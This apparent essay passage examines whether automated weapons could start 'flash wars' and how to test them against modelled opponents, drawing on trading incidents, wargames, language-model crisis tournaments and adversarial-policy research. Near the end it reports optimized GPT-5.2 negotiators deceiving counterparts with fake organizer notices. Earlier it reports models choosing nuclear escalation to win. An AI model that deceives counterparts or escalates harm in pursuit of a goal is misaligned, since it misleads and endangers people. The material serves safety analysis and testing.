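After a weapon's first operational tests, the directive requires testers to use automated tools such as simulation "whenever feasible" to check that software changes have not weakened critical safety features. Differential stress testing would suit this purpose because it can check what changed in North's boat, but it reveals little about South's.

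More detailed guidance may exist or be in preparation. The White House memorandum also gave officials 120 days, until October 3, to submit standard methods for testing AI in national security, which will be published only where appropriate. In Congress, a Senate committee has approved text that would make the Pentagon's operational test office responsible for ensuring that such weapons work against adaptive adversaries, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. The committee's text would also create a repository of failures, unintended behavior and near misses. If the repository included near misses with foreign systems, testers would have some evidence of how real opponents react, at least in encounters that stopped short of a fight.

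## The view that flash wars are unlikely

Some scholars of war accept that two automatic systems could shoot at each other, but doubt that this would happen often or start a war. If they are right, a search for runaway engagements would address only a minor danger, even if it worked perfectly. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) reports no known case of an accidental war, although states have sometimes escalated unintentionally. This record supports the scholars' view, but it is weak evidence about forces that react on their own, because people controlled the forces involved.

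### Militaries want weapons they can stop

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, directed a Pentagon policy office when the Defense Department revised its directive on autonomous weapons in 2023. In *When Speed Kills*, a 2019 article and talk, he distinguishes two possible effects of such weapons, faster action and less human control over battlefield choices. A flash war requires both, but a military can gain some speed without giving up control.

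In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) argues that many predictions of disaster assume that states will act against their own interests. Militaries want weapons that work, and weapons with large safety flaws don't. The difficulty of validating AI is already a major obstacle to the American military adopting it. Leaders also want to control how far a conflict escalates, so they are reluctant to limit their own options. The Arms Control Association's *Stopping 'Killer Robots'* calls for a ban, but it also notes that autonomous weapons could kill their own side's troops much faster than people would, which gives militaries a reason to keep a person involved in decisions.

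Kyle Bogosian goes further, arguing on the Effective Altruism Forum that if militaries decide machines are competent enough to replace people in battlefield decisions, the machines will probably be at least as good as people at avoiding errors. But this argument only addresses escalation caused by incompetence. Each navy judges competence by testing its own boat, and North's and South's boats fight even though both work as their designers intended.

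Horowitz's argument is stronger, but he makes it mainly about nuclear weapons, where trust matters more than with conventional ones. A navy that would never automate a nuclear launch might still let a small patrol boat return fire automatically. Leaders also sometimes want to limit their own choices in advance, as in the automatic blockade that Sacks described. Horowitz has imagined a similar blockade in the Cuban Missile Crisis, according to the Lowy Institute's *Speed over judgement is winning the AI arms race* (2026). He thinks the difficulty would have been convincing Moscow that the automatic weapons were really there.

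Competition can also weaken restraint, as Scharre predicts in his flash-war argument. He told Luisa Rodriguez in an October 2025 interview that senior American officers strongly want people to stay in control, but that what works on the battlefield will decide whether they do. He expects the shift to automatic warfare to take decades, which somewhat supports the skeptics, though a pair of patrol boats could be automated before the rest of the force.

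American policy calls for restraint but also contains pressure for speed. The Department of Defense requires designs that let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", though this need not mean approving each shot. The department's directive does not prohibit any particular weapon, as Horowitz told Breaking Defense (2023) before its release. The deputy secretary can also waive most of the senior review "in cases of urgent military need", according to another Breaking Defense article (2023). That need is likely to arise in a crisis, when two opposing patrols are also most likely to meet.

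In a January 2026 memo, the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, ordered its AI office to rank an extended set of projects by speed and impact and report on them every month. Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine* quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth as saying in the same memo that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The Arms Control Association reports that later that winter the Pentagon took coercive action against the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to drop contract safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons. Horowitz's argument depends on governments deciding that delay is not the greater danger. These events show that a government can decide that it is, though they don't prove that the United States will field a weapon it cannot stop.

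Horowitz also expects the danger to stability to be greatest early on, when people trust a new technology too much. In his model, they then trust it too little after disappointments, and with experience their trust comes to match its performance. Militaries could therefore field the weapons they understand least before they become as careful as he predicts.

### Distance and ammunition

A trading program can buy and sell the same shares thousands of times in a minute, but a boat with eight missiles that fires one every five seconds runs out within 40 seconds and needs resupplying. The time weapons take to cross physical space, which Tousley points out, also limits how fast a fight can spread.

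Suppose 20 pairs of opposing boats patrol a disputed line, with each pair ten nautical miles from the next. Fighting breaks out at one end and spreads only when a missile from one pair reaches the next. A missile flying at 540 knots covers that distance in 67 seconds, so the fighting reaches the last pair after about 21 minutes. That may be enough time for an admiral to order the other boats to withdraw. A market crash spreads from one stock to the next without such a delay.

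But the boats may be linked by radio. If an attack on one of North's boats automatically puts all 20 on a self-defense setting, the warning reaches the whole line in a fraction of a second. Every pair already close together could be shooting before the first missile has flown a mile. Roff worried about this kind of connection, which makes the missile's flight time almost irrelevant.

Travel time also doesn't slow cyberattacks and jamming, the exception that Tousley allowed. Skeptics can answer that the fastest kinds of attack are usually the least deadly, and that leaders have treated them that way. According to an essay in The Forge, an Australian defense publication, President Trump canceled an airstrike after Iran shot down an American Global Hawk surveillance drone in 2019, and the United States launched a cyberattack on Iranian radar and missile sites instead. This argument is weaker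 when an electronic attack changes what armed machines do. If jamming cuts the links to 20 boats with Scharre's "fail-dangerous" setting, all of them may start defending themselves with lethal force at the same time.

Distance and limited ammunition therefore do more to limit the size of a fight than to prevent one. North's and South's boats are already within range when the radar comes on, and they can fire the first shot without waiting for a supply ship.

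### Losing machines instead of people

Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at MIT, argues that governments retaliate less when they lose a drone than when they lose a pilot. MIT News' *How drones are altering contemporary warfare* (2025) describes his book on the subject, *The Remote Revolution*. When a drone is shot down, no crew member is killed or captured. Lin-Greenberg thinks the summit between Eisenhower and Khrushchev would probably have gone ahead if the American spy plane that the Soviet Union shot down in 1960 had been a drone.

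Inkstick's *Ladder Theory Part I* compares two similar incidents from 2015, when Turkey shot down a Russian drone and, a month later, a Russian jet with people aboard. The drone's loss drew no response, while the jet's caused a diplomatic crisis. Lin-Greenberg's wargames with national security professionals, which he describes in *Wargame of Drones*, also support his argument.

But people are also more willing to shoot at machines. In a review of the book, Amer Alnajar notes that surveyed officers were five times more likely to shoot down an uncrewed aircraft than an equally threatening crewed one. If drones caused five times as many shootdowns, the total risk of a wider conflict would fall only if each drone shootdown were less than a fifth as likely to lead to one as the shootdown of a crewed aircraft. Alnajar's main complaint is that Lin-Greenberg never considers whether more frequent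 but less escalatory incidents would result in less violence overall. Lin-Greenberg acknowledges the *moral hazard*, meaning that leaders take more risks when machines bear the consequences, and regards the effect of greater autonomy as an open question.

A fight that starts over a machine doesn't always stay limited to machines, as events in February 2018 showed. In The Forge's account, an armed Iranian drone flew from Syria into Israeli airspace, and Israel shot it down, then struck the base it had come from. Syrian missiles brought down an Israeli F-16 during the strikes, and Israel attacked Syrian air defenses and military positions near Damascus. Russian intervention eventually ended the exchange. The Forge treats this as uncontrolled escalation, which is too strong, because governments chose the major steps and the fighting stopped short of a general war.

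Lin-Greenberg's argument also concerns the loss of a machine, not the damage that a machine does. If South's boat sinks North's uncrewed boat, North's leaders may accept the loss. But software aiming the gun doesn't make deaths easier to accept if a shell misses and hits a crewed fishing boat.

### Leaders decide whether to go to war

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran crisis exercises in 2023 in which a rival's level of AI made no significant difference to the players' strategies. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* argues that no senior leader is likely to hand all decisions in a crisis to an algorithm. It also objects that claims about flash wars are untested and rest on literature reviews, imagined scenarios and illustrative games, though it concedes that the probability isn't zero.

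They also argue that because wars are rare, a system that learns from past data should treat an unusual deployment as something more ordinary than the start of a war. The same reasoning can apply to one of the boats. Suppose that one encounter in 10,000 is a real attack, and that North's software detects a maneuver that is 100 times as likely in an attack as in a routine encounter. The probability of an attack given that maneuver is still only about 1%. A boat that acted on such estimates would almost never fire first.

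In a crisis, though, North's analysts might raise the starting probability of an attack to 1%. The same maneuver would then raise it to about 50%, the threshold for firing first if losing the boat would be as bad as a needless fight. Many systems would not estimate a probability. South's boat, for example, fires at any fire-control radar that illuminates it, however rare real attacks are.

In *The More Dismal Science*, Lindsay (2024) argues from political science that military technology does not by itself determine whether wars begin. In the standard *bargaining model*, two states dispute something and can either divide it or fight. Fighting destroys part of what they could have shared, so rational and well-informed leaders should prefer a deal. Suppose the disputed waters are worth 100 to each country, each has an even chance of winning them, and each would suffer losses worth 20 in a war.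 War is then worth 50 − 20 = 30 to each, so both prefer any division that gives each side at least 30, and losing two boats hardly changes that calculation.

But Lindsay recognizes that automation can change the numbers. If robots do most of the fighting and a war costs each side only 5, each will want at least 45, and few deals will satisfy both. If each side also believes it has a 60% chance of winning, each expects 60 − 5 = 55 from a war, and no division of 100 gives both of them that much. At the old cost of 20, each would have settled for 40, so a deal would still have been possible. Such mutual overconfidence is plausible because, as Scharre told Rodriguez, countries can count each other's ships but can't easily compare their algorithms. Lindsay thinks that simple scenarios of robot wars can probably be discounted, but also expects encounters between automated forces to be chaotic and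 uncertain, which is bad for deterrence.

In other work in this tradition, people become more central to war. *Prediction and Judgment* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2022) argues that as machine prediction becomes easier to obtain, good data and human judgment become more valuable. *With AI, We'll See Faster Fights, but Longer Wars* (Konaev, 2019) predicts that AI will speed up urban combat but that politicians will still decide when to end a war. They may feel less pressure to stop if fewer of their soldiers die. Faster combat therefore need not mean a quick descent into war.

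Leaders' choices may still be narrowed before they have to decide. After the encounter between North and South, North's log would correctly record that South fired first, and South's would correctly record that North had aimed a weapons radar at its boat. Each government could receive an accurate report that blamed the other. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes*, a cruiser with an automated combat system, mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and killed all 290 people aboard. According to The Forge, Washington called it an accident, while Iran's leaders called it deliberate. The incident did not start a war between the two countries, so leaders can still have room to avoid war after a terrible misreading.

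Horowitz concedes that machine-speed conventional war could make a nuclear-armed state fear defeat before it could make a reasoned decision. The state might then plan to launch nuclear weapons on warning of an attack, or let local commanders launch them without further orders. According to NTI's *Risky Business*, Horowitz described the effect of conventional autonomy on crisis stability as a potentially "large risk". He doubts that states will be reckless with nuclear weapons, but accepts that fast conventional forces could put their leaders under dangerous pressure.

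### From a local exchange to a war

For the encounter between North and South to become a war, several things would have to go wrong in turn. An *engagement simulation*, which models vehicles, sensors and weapons, can represent some of them:

| What would have to happen | Can an engagement simulation represent it? |
|---|---|
| Both sides deploy systems that can fire without approval, within range of each other | As a starting assumption |
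| The systems' reactions lead to gunfire before a supervisor stops them | Yes, if the opponent model is close enough |
| The fight spreads to other units | Yes, if it includes those units and their data links |
| People die, or a side loses something its leaders will not write off | The losses, but not what they mean to leaders |
| A government concludes that the attack was deliberate, or that it cannot risk assuming otherwise | No |
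| That government orders retaliation | No |
| The other government retaliates too, and neither accepts a way out | No |

The "no" entries are not absolute, because a programmer can always write a rule for when a president retaliates, but the result would then reflect the programmer's opinion of how presidents behave. According to The Forge, Trump ordered a strike on Iran in 2019 and canceled it less than an hour before it was due. Measurements of radars and missiles probably would not have predicted either order.

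A crisis could also skip a step. If a cyberattack on ordinary military networks reached systems that also control nuclear weapons, a government might suspect preparation for a first strike before anyone had died. The steps also depend on each other, because a fight that spreads further is more likely to be interpreted as hostile. For example, a burst of fire between two boats looks like a malfunction, but if 20 boats fire at once, they appear to have been ordered to.

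The skeptics have good reasons to think that most local exchanges would end before the later steps, and an engagement simulation cannot prove them wrong. But engineers can change what happens in the earlier steps. If a search showed that one radar lock could set off the whole line, North could remove the automatic alert, and an exchange would damage two boats instead of 40.

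## Whether automatic opponents do escalate

Public reporting has not established a single meeting between opposing automatic weapons, so we can't measure directly how often they escalate. The evidence comes instead from pricing software, stock trading, wargames, language models that play national leaders, and chess engines. The simplest case involves the pricing software of two booksellers.

### Two pricing programs

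In the spring of 2011 Michael Eisen, a biologist at the University of California, Berkeley, looked on Amazon for *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print genetics textbook. Used copies started at about $35, according to Digital Trends, but the cheaper of two new copies cost $1.73 million. Eisen followed the prices for a week and found, in a blog post quoted by Adweek, that a seller called profnath set its price once a day at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's new one.

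These multipliers are gains in the same sense as the two boats' gains, so the round-trip gain was

$$R = 0.9983 \times 1.270589 \approx 1.268,$$

and both prices rose by about 27% a day. Ten more days at that rate would take the dearer copy from 2.2 million dollars to 23.7 million, which matches the peak of April 18 given in The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011). Working backward, a price of 100 dollars would have needed about six weeks to reach 1.7 million, so the loop had probably been running since February.

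Neither rule does any harm alone. Against a seller with a fixed price, either program would settle on one price. Two copies of profnath's program would have undercut each other very slowly. Profnath's owner could have tested the program in both ways without seeing the price rise.

Someone at profnath noticed and cut the price to about 106 dollars, and bordeebook's program followed it down to 135, according to the magazine Black Gate. The cut left the gain unchanged, so the book would have cost a million dollars again within six weeks if both sellers had kept their rules. Adweek later found that profnath had no copy left to sell, which ended the loop.

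So two programs with separate owners can escalate just as the linear model predicts. The escalation was slow enough that the owners had weeks to step in, but they didn't, presumably because an absurd price on an unsold book costs nobody anything. Navies would watch armed boats more closely. The case also doesn't show how common such loops are, because people retold it for its absurd price and nobody counted the pairs of pricing programs that didn't escalate.

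### The Flash Crash

The crash that gave the flash war its name was much faster, and researchers still disagree about how it worked. The staffs of two American regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission, wrote the official account, which Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues quote at length in *The Flash Crash*. At 2:32 p.m. New York time on May 6, 2010, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, whose value follows the S&P 500 index of American shares. The contracts were worth about 4.1 billion dollars in total. The program aimed to sell at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

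High-frequency traders, firms whose software buys and sells within fractions of a second, bought some of these contracts and later sold them, often to each other. From 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 they traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended with only about 200 more than they started with, according to the official report quoted in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. All of this trading counted as volume, so the fund's 9% rule would allow its program to sell about 2,400 more contracts in the next minute, although hardly anyone new was buying.

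The E-mini lost nearly 5% in three and a half minutes. By 2:45:28 buy orders had shrunk to less than 1% of their level that morning, and the exchange's software paused trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then began to climb, and by 3:08 it had almost recovered. Individual shares, which had no such pause, kept falling. Shares in Accenture, a consulting firm, traded at $39.98 at 2:46, at one cent at 2:49, and at $39.51 by 2:50.

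Kirilenko and colleagues doubt that the fast traders changed their behavior in the crash. They used records of every E-mini trade by account to identify the 16 most active accounts that bought and sold all day without building up large holdings. Those accounts never held more than about 4,000 contracts, while the fund wanted to sell 75,000. The statistical relationship between their trades and price movements was the same in the crash as on the three days before it. But the accounts sold about 2,000 contracts aggressively just before the pause, as the price fell further.

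Unchanged behavior is little reassurance about the two boats, because a fixed rule can still amplify a disturbance. The fund's sale may have started the crash, and the fast traders' ordinary reactions may have made it worse. Measuring the traders' contribution would require rerunning the day without them, which is possible only in simulation. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) point out in a paper also called *The Flash Crash* that even a simulation is difficult, because researchers do not have the algorithms that were trading that afternoon.

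Aldrich and colleagues support the official explanation that a large sale in an already nervous market caused the crash. They think it highly unlikely that the cause was Navinder Sarao, a London trader whom the American government later accused of placing fake orders. They are less sure what ended the crash. Reports of trades in a fund that tracks the S&P 500 had been arriving later and later. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the reporting system began to label these trades as late, and the recovery started almost at once. The labels may have restored traders' confidence, or the exchange's pause in trading may have restored it or let the reports catch up. CME Group, which runs the exchange, credits the pause, pointing out that the futures stopped falling at that moment while shares did not.

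A third explanation is a breakdown in the trading that normally keeps prices aligned across markets, in which traders buy in one market and sell in another. Menkveld and Yueshen offer what they call suggestive evidence for this in *The Flash Crash* (a third paper with that title). According to INSEAD Knowledge, the stocks whose prices first diverged across markets were also the first to crash. If this is right, the damage came from missing links between systems, whereas Roff's fear about the patrols in India and Pakistan was that working links would spread a fight.

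The Flash Crash is good evidence that automatic reactions can amplify each other faster than people respond, since software triggered the pause in trading. It is weaker evidence of an escalation spiral, because one large seller pushed prices in one direction while many other traders tried to avoid losses.

### Wargames with people

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, a 2020 report by the research institute RAND, draws on a wargame in which people and autonomous systems took part in a conflict. It reports that the speed of the autonomous systems "did lead to inadvertent escalation". One game can show that such escalation is plausible, but not how often it would happen. Rules or umpires also determine what the machines in a wargame do, so the result may partly reflect what the designers expected of fast machines.

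The players' choices are perhaps more informative. They switched their systems between levels of autonomy to signal resolve and commitment. If real commanders did the same, they would deliberately take people out of the loop at the worst point in a crisis. RAND also expects machines to be worse than people at interpreting signals, especially signals that the other side wants to de-escalate.

The exercises at CSIS were about a different question from RAND's, though their results seem to contradict RAND's. In two tabletop games in 2023, 29 people with at least ten years' experience in national security played the leaders of a fictional country, Green, in a crisis with a nuclear-armed rival, Purple. The organizers randomly divided them into one group that received an estimate of Purple's AI capabilities and another for which these were unknown. In each of three rounds the players responded to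 a new move by Purple, starting with a diplomatic crisis and ending with missile strikes on Green's own bases. In the first round they chose three responses from a menu of 24, and the two groups' choices did not differ significantly.

Purple's moves came from a script that escalated regardless of what the players did, so the two sides could not provoke each other into a spiral. The game also had no automatic forces. Its result is evidence only about whether officials become more aggressive when they know what AI a rival has, and it is weak evidence because each group had only about 15 people. If 30% of one group and 70% of the other would really have chosen a forceful response, a standard statistical test on groups that small would miss the difference at least a third of the time.

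The players foresaw something like the encounter between North and South. Those who had the estimate of Purple's AI thought it essential to send more surveillance craft to the region, but recognized that Purple's automated warning systems might be unable to distinguish this precaution from deliberate escalation. They hoped diplomats could clear up any misunderstanding, though this would require enough time.

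### Language models as national leaders

Researchers can use language models as automatic decision-makers on every side of a conflict and let them react to each other. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024) did this with eight simulated nations. All five models tested escalated to some degree. Those models are long out of date, and the study now matters mainly because later studies followed its design.

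Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (February 2026) describes a nuclear-crisis tournament between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both sides announced an intention and then acted, without seeing the other's choices for that turn. They chose from 30 acts described in words. Payne gave each act a number that the models did not see, ranging from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for a nuclear attack on cities. All-out conventional war was 100, and a first tactical nuclear strike was 450.

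At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games, and in 16 a side threatened the other's cities or went further. All-out nuclear attacks occurred three times. When one side acted at a nuclear level, the other de-escalated in only 25% of the cases that Payne could follow up. No model chose any of the eight acts on the ladder that conceded something.

The game's rules encouraged escalation, so these figures are less alarming than they look. After each turn, the side that had acted at the higher level of escalation gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a lead of five points won the game. A restrained player would therefore almost always lose to an unrestrained one. The rules also rewarded the first nuclear strike. When the program awarded territory, a threat against cities counted as 350 before anyone had used a nuclear weapon and 850 afterwards, so the player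 who used one first more than doubled the value of its own later threats.

Some of the instructions also encouraged escalation. According to the prompt in the scenario about fear of a first strike, the side that struck first would probably survive and hesitation meant annihilation, so a model that attacked was following the advice it had been given.

Payne also built in accidents. Each act at or above the level of nuclear signaling had a 5% to 15% chance of moving one to three rungs up the ladder, and the opponent saw only the result. If both sides stay at those levels for ten turns with a 10% risk each time, the chance of at least one accident is

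$$1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 0.88,$$

close to the 86% of games in which Payne recorded one. Accidents never moved an act down, so they worked like the ratchet that turned the boats' harmless errors into a spiral. Two of the three all-out attacks came about this way. GPT-5.2 had chosen 725 in one case and 950 in the other, and the program raised both to 1,000.

Some pairs escalated little under the same rules, so escalation depended on the pair as well as on the game, as it does for the two boats. In a scenario about keeping allies' trust, GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns and neither side went beyond 125, which stands for announcing that it is considering nuclear weapons. In the same scenario, Claude and Gemini reached 850 and their game ended in 16 turns.

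GPT-5.2 also escalated much further when a game had a deadline. The median of its highest acts was 175 in games without a deadline and 900 in games with one. Payne cautions that the games with deadlines used different scenarios, which may have contributed to the difference. In one game, GPT-5.2 mostly held back for 18 turns, and Gemini predicted that it would stay below the nuclear threshold because it habitually threatened more than it did. On turn 19, GPT-5.2 chose a campaign of nuclear strikes, which an accident then raised to an all-out attack. A tester who had watched the first 18 turns would also have wrongly predicted restraint.

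It is less clear that the models escalated because they misread each other. Before acting, each had to predict the opponent's next move. On average, GPT-5.2 expected acts 43 points milder than the real ones, Gemini expected acts 55 points harsher, and Claude was off by only 6. If expecting too much aggression were the main cause, a game between two copies of Claude should have been fairly calm, but they used nuclear weapons by turn 4 and finished the game on turn 7. The 6 is an average over all of Claude's games, so its predictions may have been worse when it played itself. However, its written reasoning also suggests that misreading was not the main cause, because it repeatedly justified escalation as the way to win.

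In Sacks's terms, most of the escalation was deliberate and some was accidental. The tournament is good evidence that models will escalate when they are playing to win and escalation helps them do so. It provides much less evidence about inadvertent escalation.

The comparison with people is also uncertain, because no humans played Payne's game. Payne cites a 2024 experiment by Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models were also very sensitive to how the researchers worded the scenario. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics. Payne also expected newer models to replace these three shortly, and they since have.

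### Chess engines

Chess offers far more games, and people and machines play it by the same rules. Cerioli, Lee and Servedio (2025), in *AI sustains higher strategic tension than humans in chess*, compared 1,200 games between grandmasters with 1,200 between the engines Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero. They represented each position as a network whose points are the pieces and contested squares. A line joins two pieces if one attacks or defends the other, and joins a piece to any empty square it controls. Their measure of tension is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix that records which points are joined. Two pieces joined only to each other score 1, three pieces all joined to one another score 2, and a dense network of threats scores much higher.

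Tension peaked higher in the human games, mostly in positions that came out of well-known openings. After that, grandmasters exchanged pieces and simplified the board, while the engines left threats unresolved for much longer. Stronger human players also sustained more tension over a game than weaker ones, people sustained more when they had longer to think, and engines sustained more when they searched deeper. A greater ability to calculate complicated positions would explain all of these differences, so the gap between engines and grandmasters may have little to do with engines being machines.

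High tension does not necessarily mean aggression. Random moves produced extremely high tension, and an engine that leaves a capture available for 20 moves is in one sense delaying an attack. At sea, such a delay might count as restraint, but it would also leave more time for something to go wrong. If a sensor fault has a 1% chance of setting off a shot in each minute that two boats threaten each other, the risk of a shot is about 10% over ten minutes and 26% over half an hour.

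Chess, as an analogy for war, leaves out most of what makes the boats' encounter dangerous. Both players see the whole board, so a bad sensor can't make either of them mistake a blocking move for an attack. One side's win is the other's loss, so there is no disaster that both would want to avoid. Capturing pieces is also part of the game, whereas North and South both wanted to get through the day without firing.

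### Encounters that last seconds

Chess and Payne's tournament are also poor tests of the flash-war argument because nothing changes in either game until a player moves, and each side knows exactly what the other did last. The delay in Richardson's equations is therefore zero, so neither side can overshoot by reacting to old information. A player also gains nothing by being faster. The models in Payne's tournament wrote about 1,200 words per side on each turn, and a supervisor could have read them all before letting the game continue, whereas North's boat makes two decisions a second.

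Little evidence comes from real-time encounters. The programs in the Flash Crash reacted to each other within seconds, but they were trading rather than fighting. The aircraft in Lee and colleagues' simulations were trying to avoid each other, and the two sides in Braafladt's air battle were already at war.

An experiment on the boats' problem would have to start in peace, give each side rules that its designers wrote without seeing the other's, and have both act on late and imperfect sensor data. It would also have to count the encounters in which nothing happened. That count is missing for the booksellers and the stock market, so we can't use those examples to calculate how often automatic opponents escalate.

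## How far the findings depend on the assumed opponent

In a simulator, unlike at sea, a tester can count every encounter, including those in which nothing happens. But the count depends on which opponent the boat meets. In the gain model, the version of North's boat with an effective gain of 1.08 gets into a spiral with any South whose effective gain exceeds 0.926. Suppose that one team of North's analysts thinks South's effective gain lies between 0.5 and 1.0, with every value equally likely. The share of possible Souths that produce a spiral is then

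$$\frac{1.0 - 0.926}{1.0 - 0.5} \approx 0.15.$$

Another team thinks South reacts more strongly and puts the range at 0.8 to 1.3. Its share is

$$\frac{1.3 - 0.926}{1.3 - 0.8} \approx 0.75.$$

North's boat is identical in both calculations, so the difference between 15% and 75% comes entirely from the analysts' assumptions.

The teams agree on some conclusions, including that correcting the boat's overreading helps. If North's engineers make this correction, the limit rises to 1.11 and the two shares drop to zero and 38%, though the teams still disagree about how dangerous the boat is.

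### When a new opponent reverses a comparison

Comparisons between two systems can also depend on the opponent. One example comes from nuPlan, a simulator for self-driving software built from recorded traffic. In its usual reactive mode, the other cars follow a simple rule that only changes their speed. *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaced them with cars controlled by a model that had learned from data how to react. On a set of hard scenarios, a driving program called PDM-Closed, which relies on hand-written rules, fell from 75.2 points to 67.3. PlanTF, which had learned to imitate human drivers, rose from 60.3 to 73.4 and overtook it.

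Part of this reversal may come from the scoring. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) points out that some of nuPlan's scoring rules reward a program for staying close to what the human driver did in the recording. Once the surrounding cars react, the human's route may no longer be possible, and a program loses points for leaving it even if it drives well. Someone testing armed boats could make the same mistake by scoring encounters on how far they depart from recorded patrols.

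The choice of opponent also affects some systems more than others. *CaRL* (2025) compared traffic that replays a recording with traffic that reacts by rule. The program Diffusion Planner scored 90 in replayed traffic and 83 in reacting traffic, while PDM-Closed scored above 92 in both. A reacting opponent is not always realistic, either. *Flow Matching-Based Autonomous Driving Planning with Advanced Interactive Behavior Modeling* (2025) notes that nuPlan's rule can make the surrounding cars behave unnaturally.

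### Four ways to build a South

North's testers could write South's policy from doctrine, learn it from records, train it to win, or search for the version that causes the most trouble. Each method tends to find some failures and miss others.

Military simulations traditionally use scripted opponents. According to Gorton and colleagues, developers interview experts, turn the answers into a conceptual model, and program it as something like a decision tree. Knowledge can get lost at each step. The resulting enemies are so predictable that instructors who train fighter pilots have to control much of their behavior by hand. Scripts are good for exposing conflicts between written rules, such as North's rule about radar and South's rule about returning fire, and anyone can see which line caused the conflict. But they can't expose problems that depend on what the experts forgot, simplified or did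 not know.

A model trained on patrol records can pick up habits that no manual mentions, such as crews blocking more slowly than doctrine requires. But it will produce a response to a fire-control radar lock even if the records contain no such lock, and a careless tester could mistake that extrapolation for evidence.

An opponent trained to win exposes tactical weaknesses but may miss disasters that hurt both sides equally. The results also depend on how thoroughly the opponent searches for a good plan. In the planning benchmark by Vidra and colleagues, an advantage score of 0.5 means that both sides' plans are equally good. Blue averaged 0.516, a small lead, when Red drew a single plan. Blue's average fell to 0.498, a slight deficit, when Red chose the better of two plans, and to 0.479 when Red chose the best of 16.

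Win rates can also be similar when Red behaves differently. When Red weighed fidelity to military doctrine as well as the quality of its plans, it chose a different plan in 56% of the scenarios, yet Blue's win rate was 80% instead of 82%, a difference of one scenario in 50. A tester looking for escalation would still need to know which plan Red chose, because one may start with a blocking maneuver and the other with a missile.

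Searching for the worst case is the most likely way to find a failure, but the failure it finds is also the most likely to depend on the opponent doing something no navy would do. The rules and rationality requirements used in driving and cooking games can reduce this problem, but they still allow many strange opponents.

### What happened when researchers changed the opponent

The clearest early evidence on strange opponents comes from simulated sports. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) trained opponents against humanoid robots that had learned by playing many games against earlier opponents. In one game, a runner has to get past a blocker to a finish line. A normal blocker won 47% of games. The adversarial blocker won 86% by falling in a contorted heap and never standing up, which made the runner stumble.

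Blockers that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of games, so strange behavior alone does not explain the runner's losses to the adversarial blocker. A tester who had tried only normal, random and limp blockers would have missed the weakness. Gleave and colleagues traced it by hiding the blocker's position from the runner. This "blind" runner did worse against a normal blocker but beat the adversarial one in 99% of games. The adversarial blocker was therefore winning through what the runner saw, not by getting in its way.

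Training the runner further against this adversary cut the adversary's success rate from 87% to about 10%. But a new adversary trained against the improved runner won at least as often as the first had, by lying down and tripping the runner. A runner trained only against the first adversary also lost its ability to deal with a normal blocker.

Experiments in Go tested the reverse case, in which the opponent stays the same and the system under test changes. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary that won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. The adversary lost to human amateurs, but it beat KataGo by luring it into letting the adversary capture a large ring of stones. Against two other superhuman programs, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, the same adversary won only 6.1% and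 3.5% of games. But human experts who studied the trick could use it to beat several superhuman programs consistently, so the weakness was widespread even though the adversary's exact play rarely worked against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo.

Later attempts to repair KataGo had mixed success. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested a version trained on positions from the ring attack. The original adversary never beat this version, but after further training with 8% of the computing used for the defense, it won 92% of games with a slight variation of the same attack.

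The researchers then alternated between training the attacker and the defender for nine rounds. The final defender beat all eight earlier attackers from this process, but a new attacker won 81% of games after training with less than 5% of the computing power used to train the defender. The new attacker did less well when the defender searched more positions before each move. Replacing KataGo's type of neural network with another did not remove the weakness either.

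All these attackers trained against a copy of the system they were attacking. South may never have a copy of North's system, but North's testers do, so they can build purpose-made opponents in the same way. The percentages should not be applied to combat, because in these games one side's loss is the other's win and neither side has to avoid a disaster for both. The findings on repairs still serve as a warning that a new version of North's boat may have the same flaw even if it does not escalate against the version of South's system that exposed it.

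### Opponents that seek a profit

Recent work has moved from games with a winner to bargaining, where both sides can gain. In *Profit is the Red Team* (2026), Wang, Politi and colleagues had GPT-5.2 bargain with six language models, including another copy of itself, over how to split 100 units. Each side had costs of 30, so a deal left 40 units of profit to share, and both got nothing if either walked away. With ordinary instructions, GPT-5.2 averaged a profit of 20 to 22 against each model. A program then repeatedly varied GPT-5.2's instructions and kept the most profitable versions.

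After this search, its average profit rose by 18.85 to 44.5, depending on the target, and ranged from 39 to 65. Any profit above 40 means the other side accepted a loss when it could have walked away. The optimized versions sent fake notices from the game's organizers and claimed that the display had swapped the two sides' shares, although nobody had told them to deceive.

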